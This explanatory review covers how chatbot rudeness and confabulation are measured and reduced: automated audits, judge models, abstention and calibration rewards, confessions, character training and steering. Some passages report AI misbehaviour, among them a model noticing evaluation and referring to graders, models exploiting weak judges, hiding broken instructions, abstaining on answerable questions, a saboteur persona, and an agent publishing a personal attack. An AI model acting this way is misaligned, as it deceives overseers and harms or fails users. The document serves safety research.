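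Anthropic tests for a wider range of behaviour with an *automated audit*, in which one model investigates another. The audit starts from about 2,100 descriptions of situations, most of them written by hand. For each one, an investigator model invents the details and plays the user. It can write the system prompt, supply fake tool results, and rewind a conversation to try a different approach. A judge model then reads the whole exchange and scores it on several dozen scales that go up to 10. Each Claude model goes through about 4,100 of these sessions, each of which can contain dozens of conversations.

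Two of the scales measure how the model treats the user. "Condescension toward the user" means taking "a superior, lecturing, or adversarial stance", and a "wet blanket" model is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Another scale, "character drift", measures whether a model loses its good traits in very long conversations, as Bing's chatbot seemed to. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be broadly similar in character to earlier models, but it was less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a wet blanket.

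These scores are useful mainly for comparing models. The judge scores every session on nearly every scale, even when the situation gives the model no reason to be rude, so an average depends heavily on which situations the auditors chose. The averages can also hide rare outbursts, as with the average toxicity scores for Comment Robert, and Anthropic acknowledges that some behaviour is too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions.

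There are few published tests of hostility towards users compared with tests of factual accuracy. The condescension scale is the most direct measure in these system cards, but it combines lecturing and attacks in one score, so it doesn't show how often Claude insults people. Ye and colleagues tested composure and threats more directly, but they used small research models. Artificial Analysis's newer benchmark, AA-PersonalityBench, uses 30 judged traits to measure how models communicate, but it doesn't measure how often they insult users.

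A model's description of its own character is a poor guide to its behaviour. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, gave 25 models 240 statements to rate and 60 short scenarios. Earlier studies had used questionnaires written for people, but Contreras based this one on things that language models do. The models' answers still did not predict how they behaved. A chatbot that describes itself as patient may therefore be no less likely to snap at a user.

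### Judges that make mistakes

Most of these tests use a model to judge the replies, because having people read them all would be too slow and expensive. Müller and colleagues warn that a judge model has the same weaknesses as other language models, so researchers need to check it against human ratings. For example, when OpenAI staff read the GPT-5.2 replies that had failed a test about images and self-harm, they found that the grader had marked acceptable ones as failures.

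Judge models do better when they have something to compare a reply with. In Monperrus's study, where the true biography was available, the best judges scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of inventions a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Tone has no such reference, and irony is an obvious risk, since an automatic classifier missed the mockery in Comment Robert's replies. A judge that reads the whole conversation has a better chance of noticing mockery, but testers would need to include ironic insults that people had already labelled to measure how often it does.

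When a fault is rare, even a small error rate in the judge can badly distort the measured rate. Suppose that one reply in 1,000 is abusive, and that a judge catches 90% of abusive replies but wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 replies, it would flag 90 abusive ones and 999 non-abusive ones. The measured rate of abuse would be about 1.1% instead of 0.1%, and more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. People would have to read the flagged replies before relying on the total.

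A judge may also miss the same faults as the model it is judging. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 was the judge and one of the two investigators. If Mythos 5 does not flag a certain kind of remark as patronising, Mythos 5.1 could make such remarks without lowering its score. A judge from another company, or a sample of human readers, would help to reveal these omissions.

Users can judge replies themselves, but they may not know whether a reply is true. Müller and colleagues had 193 people try to provoke hallucinations and then rate the model on a scale from −1 to +1. The participants gave it 0.34 for factual accuracy and only 0.09 for presenting information non-deceptively. Nobody checked the replies, so the ratings measure only how reliable the model seemed to the participants.

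### Artificial conversations and leaked questions

A test with one question and one reply cannot detect a fault that develops over time. Anthropic's audit includes longer conversations, but the company lists very long ones among the audit's blind spots, along with languages other than English and groups of agents working together. Yuanbao's insults were in Chinese and followed repeated requests for changes, so such an audit could easily miss a similar fault. The system prompt also affects results. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, so a test without them measures a slightly different product from the one on the website.

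A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Anthropic uses a judge to find remarks in which a model speculates that it is being evaluated, and found about as many from Mythos 5.1 as from earlier models. Early in reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 also referred to a grader in most of the longer coding tasks, although the instructions had not mentioned one. By the end of training, it did so in about 5% of the tasks that taught it to be safe and helpful. If a model is polite partly because it expects a grade, an audit will underestimate how often it is rude to users. Counting remarks misses any awareness that a model doesn't put into words, so Anthropic also examines the model's activations.

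The questions and answers in benchmarks that anyone can download may also end up in a model's training text. The model can then score well because it has memorised the answers. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing scores on its public questions with scores on the ones it keeps secret. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores on the public questions were on average 0.2 points lower. Leaks had therefore not inflated scores in general, though the average could hide a model that had memorised the answers.

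A model with web search can also find leaked answers online during a test. In a correction to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that an improved check had found 11 more such cases in one version of BrowseComp, a test of web research. When the company blocked the leaked pages and reran those 11 problems, the model still solved eight, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

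## Trials of remedies

A model can lower its hallucination rate by declining most questions, as MiniCPM5-1B did. A fair trial of a remedy therefore has to count refusals and lost correct answers as well as errors, and compare the model with and without the remedy. Most published trials use open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to the leading chatbots.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

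Kalai and colleagues found that telling a model about a penalty for wrong answers did not stop it guessing. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) built the penalty into training instead, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

During this training, the model answers each question several times. The method then makes replies that beat the group's average reward more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their *advantage*:

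advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model gives two replies when asked where the retired piano tuner was born, "I don't know" and "Leeds", and Leeds is wrong. The rewards are 0 and −1, with an average of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. "I don't know" gets an advantage of +1 and "Leeds" gets −1, so the model learns to abstain. Under a simpler reward, which gives −1 to everything except a correct answer, both replies get −1, so the model learns nothing from the question. If one reply is correct and the other is "I don't know", the three-way reward gives the abstention an advantage of −1, so it discourages abstention on questions the model can answer.

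Wei and colleagues tried several rewards on Llama 3.1 8B, giving the model retrieved documents and factual questions from a set called CRAG.

| Training | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward, abstention earns 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |
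| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |

Per 100 questions, the model trained with the three-way reward gave about four fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer false ones than a model rewarded only for correct answers. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, it abstained 84.5% of the time, while models trained only for accuracy gave false answers to nearly all of them.

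The models declined to answer much more often without the documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, Llama's false answers fell from 53% to 21% and its correct answers barely changed (32% before, 31% after), but the share of questions it declined rose from 15% to almost half. Qwen2.5-7B declined more than two-thirds of the questions, and its accuracy fell by four percentage points. Users might prefer this to false answers, but so many refusals would probably lead them to look for another chatbot.

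Poorly designed training can make a model abstain on almost everything. For comparison, Wei and colleagues tested an older method called R-Tuning. They sampled 256 answers to each training question, replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" if all 256 were wrong, and trained the model on the resulting answers. On school mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, this model declined 91% and solved 2%, whereas the original model had solved 83%. The model trained with the three-way reward solved 85% and declined 3%, so it had not simply learned to abstain.

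### Stating a confidence level

A model can also answer and state how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1.

| Stated confidence | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 |
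| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model's best guess about the piano tuner's birthplace has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% confidence, its average reward is 0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81, or −0.27. If it states 30%, its average reward is +0.09, the highest possible for this guess. When the stated confidence equals the probability p that the answer is right, the average reward is p², so the model also does better by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

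Other scoring rules can reward deliberate errors, because a model that gives an absurd answer and states 0% confidence in it is perfectly calibrated. If the logarithmic score, another common measure of calibration, replaced the squared term, a guess with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, would earn −0.31 on average, while the absurd answer would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that their own reward does not have this problem.

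In one trial, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph in a third of the examples and both in another third. They then grouped answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.37 after ordinary training that rewarded correct answers and 0.03 after training with a new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%, respectively). On six other tests, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still large.

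A model can be well calibrated without helping users decide which answers to doubt. A model that gave 62% confidence for every answer would have been almost perfectly calibrated on the main test, but its confidence would have been useless for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The trained model was better at this, with an AUROC of 0.69, but hiding all its low-confidence answers would still hide many correct ones.

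Later studies vary the reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same formula. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a model for matching an entropy-based estimate of its uncertainty, instead of checking its confidence against whether each answer was right.

### Looking things up

In *retrieval*, a program searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input, so the model does not have to rely on what it learned in training. Google's LaMDA was an early chatbot that did this (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022, *LaMDA*). It drafted a reply, wrote search queries to check the draft, read the results and revised it. When a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, LaMDA's draft included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró, whose career was largely over when she held her first solo exhibitions. After searching, LaMDA wrote instead that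 she had practised Japanese flower arrangement, and linked to a museum page.

The researchers measured *groundedness*, the share of replies making claims about the world that raters could support from a known source. It rose from 57.9% in the pretrained model to 73.2% in the finished one, but about two-thirds of the increase came from training on the quality and safety of replies, before the model learned to search. The raters also ignored claims about people who are not publicly known, such as "I baked three cakes last week", because LaMDA was allowed to improvise a persona. The measure therefore excluded stories about the chatbot's own life and would probably have missed a false biography of somebody like Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

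A citation can also make a wrong answer look reliable. When a user asked LaMDA how many apples would be left after giving away 18,371 of 184,624, it answered six and linked to a homework site.

Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind, showed its search results beside its answers. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), raters found that 78% of the answers given with evidence were plausible and supported by it. Supported answers can still be false if the source is wrong, so the researchers also fact-checked 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a model that could not search. They rated 63% of Sparrow's replies fully true, compared with 44% of the other model's. That model also lacked Sparrow's other training, so search may not explain the whole difference.

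Retrieval does not always reduce false answers. When Wei and colleagues gave documents to the untrained Llama model, its average share of correct answers rose from 32% to 38%, but its false answers also rose, from 53% to 54%, because it abstained less. Qwen's false answers fell from 61% to 47%. Combining retrieval with training on the abstention reward reduced Llama's false answers to 19% and raised its correct answers to 44%.

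A link that won't open, like the one Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT, is a harder test. The closest situation in these trials is the set of questions from which Damani and colleagues removed the relevant paragraphs. A model trained only for correct answers stayed badly overconfident on that set, while training with the confidence reward nearly eliminated the overconfidence. But those models still had other paragraphs to read. A failed link may leave a model with only the address, which often contains enough words to suggest a plausible article.

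The software around the model can help because it can detect whether a page loaded. LaMDA's search tools returned an empty list when they could not handle a query, so the model had to interpret the empty list correctly. An explicit error message would be clearer, though ChatGPT's first reply to Riehl was that it could not read the link, and it still produced a summary when he persisted. The software could more strictly block any summary or quotation of a page that had not loaded, and users would lose only answers that could not have been based on the page.

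### Owning up afterwards

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to make models report their own faults. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer, when asked, with a *confession* that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model rewards the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a fault never lowers the reward for the answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide one.

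In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although some of the counts were wrong. Its confession stated that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

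When the researchers used a weak judge, the model's main answers got worse as it learned to exploit the judge, but its confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests that admitting what it had done was easier for the model than inventing a convincing cover story.

The method is less promising for sincere errors. Most failures to confess occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. A confession should therefore work better for a false claim to have used a laptop, which the model can compare with the record of the conversation, than for a birthday that it has no evidence is wrong. The confession also comes after the answer, so a user may already have believed the false claim. An operator could hold back each answer until the model had written its confession, but this would make the chatbot slower. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and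 recommends confessions for monitoring rather than prevention.

### LaMDA, Sparrow and the rule against insults

LaMDA's developers also tried to make it safer. They asked raters to judge replies from conversations in which people had often tried to provoke it, and counted a reply as safe if at least two of three raters found no violation of the safety rules. The largest pretrained model scored 88% and one with about a seventieth of its parameters scored 84.8%, so making the model bigger did little to improve safety. When LaMDA was playing Mount Everest and a user asked how tall it was, it replied in part, "You are probably not worthy of such information yet."

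Thoppilan and colleagues collected safety ratings for about 48,000 turns of conversation and trained LaMDA to predict them. LaMDA then wrote several candidate replies to each message and discarded any that it predicted to be unsafe. When playing the part of Mount Everest, it now gave the mountain's height, and its safety score rose to 95.2%. The score covers dangerous advice and prejudice as well as rudeness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer insults.

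Sparrow's developers separated these faults by writing 23 rules, including bans on threats, insults and claims to have feelings. They showed paid participants one rule at a time and asked them to trick the chatbot into breaking it. The developers used the results to train a model that predicts violations, and they based Sparrow's reward on both this model's predictions and predictions of which replies people would prefer. After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of such conversations. Training on people's preferences alone made violations more common.

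However, Sparrow was no better than the models without this training on insults, stereotypes, or medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that one reason was a lack of data, because they had limited how many upsetting conversations participants had to take part in. Many of the people choosing the better reply had also never worked with the rules, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing.

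### Training a character

*Constitutional AI*, a method from Anthropic, reduces the need for such ratings by having a model criticise its own replies according to written principles. Developers also use it for *character training*, which aims to give a chatbot stable traits such as patience or curiosity. Companies keep the details of their methods private, but *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete method.

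The process begins with a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. The constitution for a humorous character allows gentle teasing "provided it remains respectful".

A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, then reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without seeing the constitution. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model on these pairs of replies, making the in-character replies more likely and its original replies less likely.

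In the last stage, the model writes 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia article about itself, and has 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then train it on all of this text.

One study used system prompts, steering and character training to give 11 characters to each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then told the models to stop role-playing to see whether they would drop the characters. Models that had the character only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Steering worked well in two of the models but poorly in Qwen. Character training was the most reliable method on average.

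In another test, the researchers started a conversation with an ordinary reply from the original model and asked the trained one to continue. A program that tried to identify the character from the continuation scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama after the full recipe, and 0.79 without the last stage. This is encouraging for developers who want a chatbot to stay kind after a bad start. But the tests measured how recognisable a character was, not how often it insulted people. The recipe also works for unpleasant characters, and one of the 11 was a saboteur who gives harmful advice disguised as help.

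Maiya and colleagues report that training a benign character did little or no damage to a model's abilities. Their results show a possible exception on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a candid character and to 47.4% with a loving one, drops several times the margin of error. Llama lost up to three points and Gemma lost none.

### Steering during training

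A developer may want to train a model on data that is useful but teaches it a bad trait. The developer can subtract the trait's persona vector whenever the model writes, but strong steering can make the text incoherent. In *preventative steering*, the developer instead adds the vector while the model learns from the data, then removes it when training is over.

Suppose the data would push the model towards ten units of sycophancy. If the vector already supplies all ten, the model can match the data without changing its parameters to become more sycophantic, and the sycophancy should disappear when the developer removes the vector. If the vector supplies only six, training may change the parameters to supply the other four, which remain after the vector is removed.

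In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether the method has other effects. They trained three models on data that encourages hallucination or sycophancy, with different amounts of steering, and then sent them harmful requests. The table shows the results for hallucination. The last two columns give the share of attempts to obtain harmful content that succeeded on the HarmBench test.

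| Model | Hallucination score, strongest steering | Attacks succeeding, no steering | Attacks succeeding, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering was not very effective against hallucination, but it made the models much more likely to refuse harmful requests. This may be partly because the training data had weakened their refusals and the vector prevented some of that damage. Without steering, 61% of attacks on Llama succeeded after training on the hallucination data, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data.

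The side effects of steering against sycophancy were smaller and less consistent. Llama became less sycophantic, but the share of successful attacks rose from 8.2% to 11.9% on HarmBench and fell on a second test. On the second test, the largest model complied with 59% of the unsafe requests, up from 42%. Coherence and general knowledge hardly changed in any of the models, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the effect on refusals.

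Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller changes could be chance. They also counted only responses to unsafe requests, so their results do not show whether models that became more cautious also refused harmless questions.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried a form of steering that acts only when a model drifts too far from its usual character. They call it *activation capping*, although it actually sets a minimum:

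new activations = old activations − v × min(p − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction of the Assistant Axis, p is the model's current position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and p is 7, min(2, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If p is 3, min(−2, 0) is −2, so the formula raises p by 2, to 5.

The researchers set the minimum close to the average position of the model's ordinary replies. They applied it in eight of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They then tested the models with 1,100 prompts that told them to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%. It did not lower the models' overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

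Many attacks still worked. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, such prompts had succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of roughly 26% to 35%. The researchers also used these tests to choose the layers and the minimum, so the result may look better than it would on new prompts.

The trials of activation capping measured harmful content in general rather than insults. Capping might have helped with Bing if the model had drifted from its usual position, but it would do nothing about an abusive reply from a model that was still near that position. It could also spoil role-play that users want, such as playing a villain in a story, and none of the four ability tests measured that. Most companies that build on a commercial model could not use capping because they have no access to the model's activations.

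### What operators can do

An operator who cannot retrain or steer a model can still change its system prompt. A short instruction can have a large effect. After a single greeting in which it introduced itself as Mount Everest, LaMDA stayed in the role in 91% of its messages. But Maiya and colleagues found that a user can often undo such a character by telling the model to stop role-playing. An instruction to be polite is therefore worth including, but it is weak protection on its own. Removing a bad instruction may be more useful, as it was with Grok.

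The evidence for limiting the length of conversations is mixed. Lu and colleagues examined what moves a model along the Assistant Axis. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that a model's position depends mainly on the user's latest message and much less on its previous position. In their tests, conversations about code stayed close to the Assistant for up to 15 turns.

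A five-turn limit like Microsoft's would not stop a user from causing drift with a single message that presses the chatbot about its inner life. It might still help, because users' messages depend on what was said earlier, and a new conversation removes earlier hostility from the model's input. To measure the benefit, an operator could randomly assign users different limits and compare how often the chatbot becomes abusive at each turn.

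Evidence about human review comes from incidents rather than trials. The operator of MJ Rathbun did not read the attack on Shambaugh before the agent published it, but any reviewer would have noticed that it was a personal attack. Even professional journalists, at Ars Technica, published invented quotations. A reviewer can recognize an insult just by reading the text, but can catch a false quotation only by checking the source, as Riehl did with the lawsuit. Review before publication should therefore be much better at stopping personal attacks than confabulation, unless the reviewer checks every claim. It is also impractical for live conversations, where users expect a reply within seconds.

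### Warmth, honesty and bluntness

Training a chatbot to be warm can make it less accurate, even though it seems an obvious way to prevent insults. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

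In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), models trained to be warm had an error rate 7.4 percentage points higher, on average, than the original models, which got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and to about 12 points when they said they were sad. In the paper's example, most models reject the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response".

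The researchers then looked for other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the change in errors ranged from a rise of three points to a fall of 13, so further training alone was not enough to cause the problem. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people often soften or hide the truth to protect a relationship, and models may have learned the same habit from human writing. *Nature* published the study in April 2026, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

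An operator can cause the same problem without training the model. Ibrahim and colleagues used the system prompt to ask two of the original models to be warm. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by as much as 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

Traits other than warmth may also lower accuracy. In the trial by Maiya and colleagues, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell almost as much with a candid character, meant to tell hard truths, as with a loving one. The test was multiple-choice, so it may not show how either character would answer a worried user.

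It is less clear whether training a model to be direct makes it ruder. Ibrahim and colleagues counted the cold models' factual errors but did not count insults. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, steering Gemma towards a sceptical character reduced how often it sided with the user's opinion by 9.6 percentage points, and in one example it disagreed politely, writing "I must respectfully disagree". Qwen, steered the same way, answered all 16 factual test questions correctly. This suggests that a model can disagree more without becoming hostile or inaccurate, though this study did not measure rudeness either.

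However, other examples suggest that directness may be safe only when a model's character is respectful. When a user repeated a rumour that vaccines are mostly a way for doctors to make money, the sarcastic character trained by Maiya and colleagues rejected the claim but also mocked the user: "Another brilliant observation from the depths of internet research, no doubt." One of the three instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour was to be blunt.

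Abstention, though meant to reduce confabulation, could also lead a chatbot to insult users more often. Zeng and colleagues found that users were more often hostile after a model apologised. A chatbot that declines to answer half of the questions it is asked might annoy them too, and it might then copy their tone.

Researchers could test these conflicts by training warm, cold and frequently abstaining versions of the same model. They would send each version the same questions, some polite and some abusive, and have people count the false statements and personal remarks in the replies.
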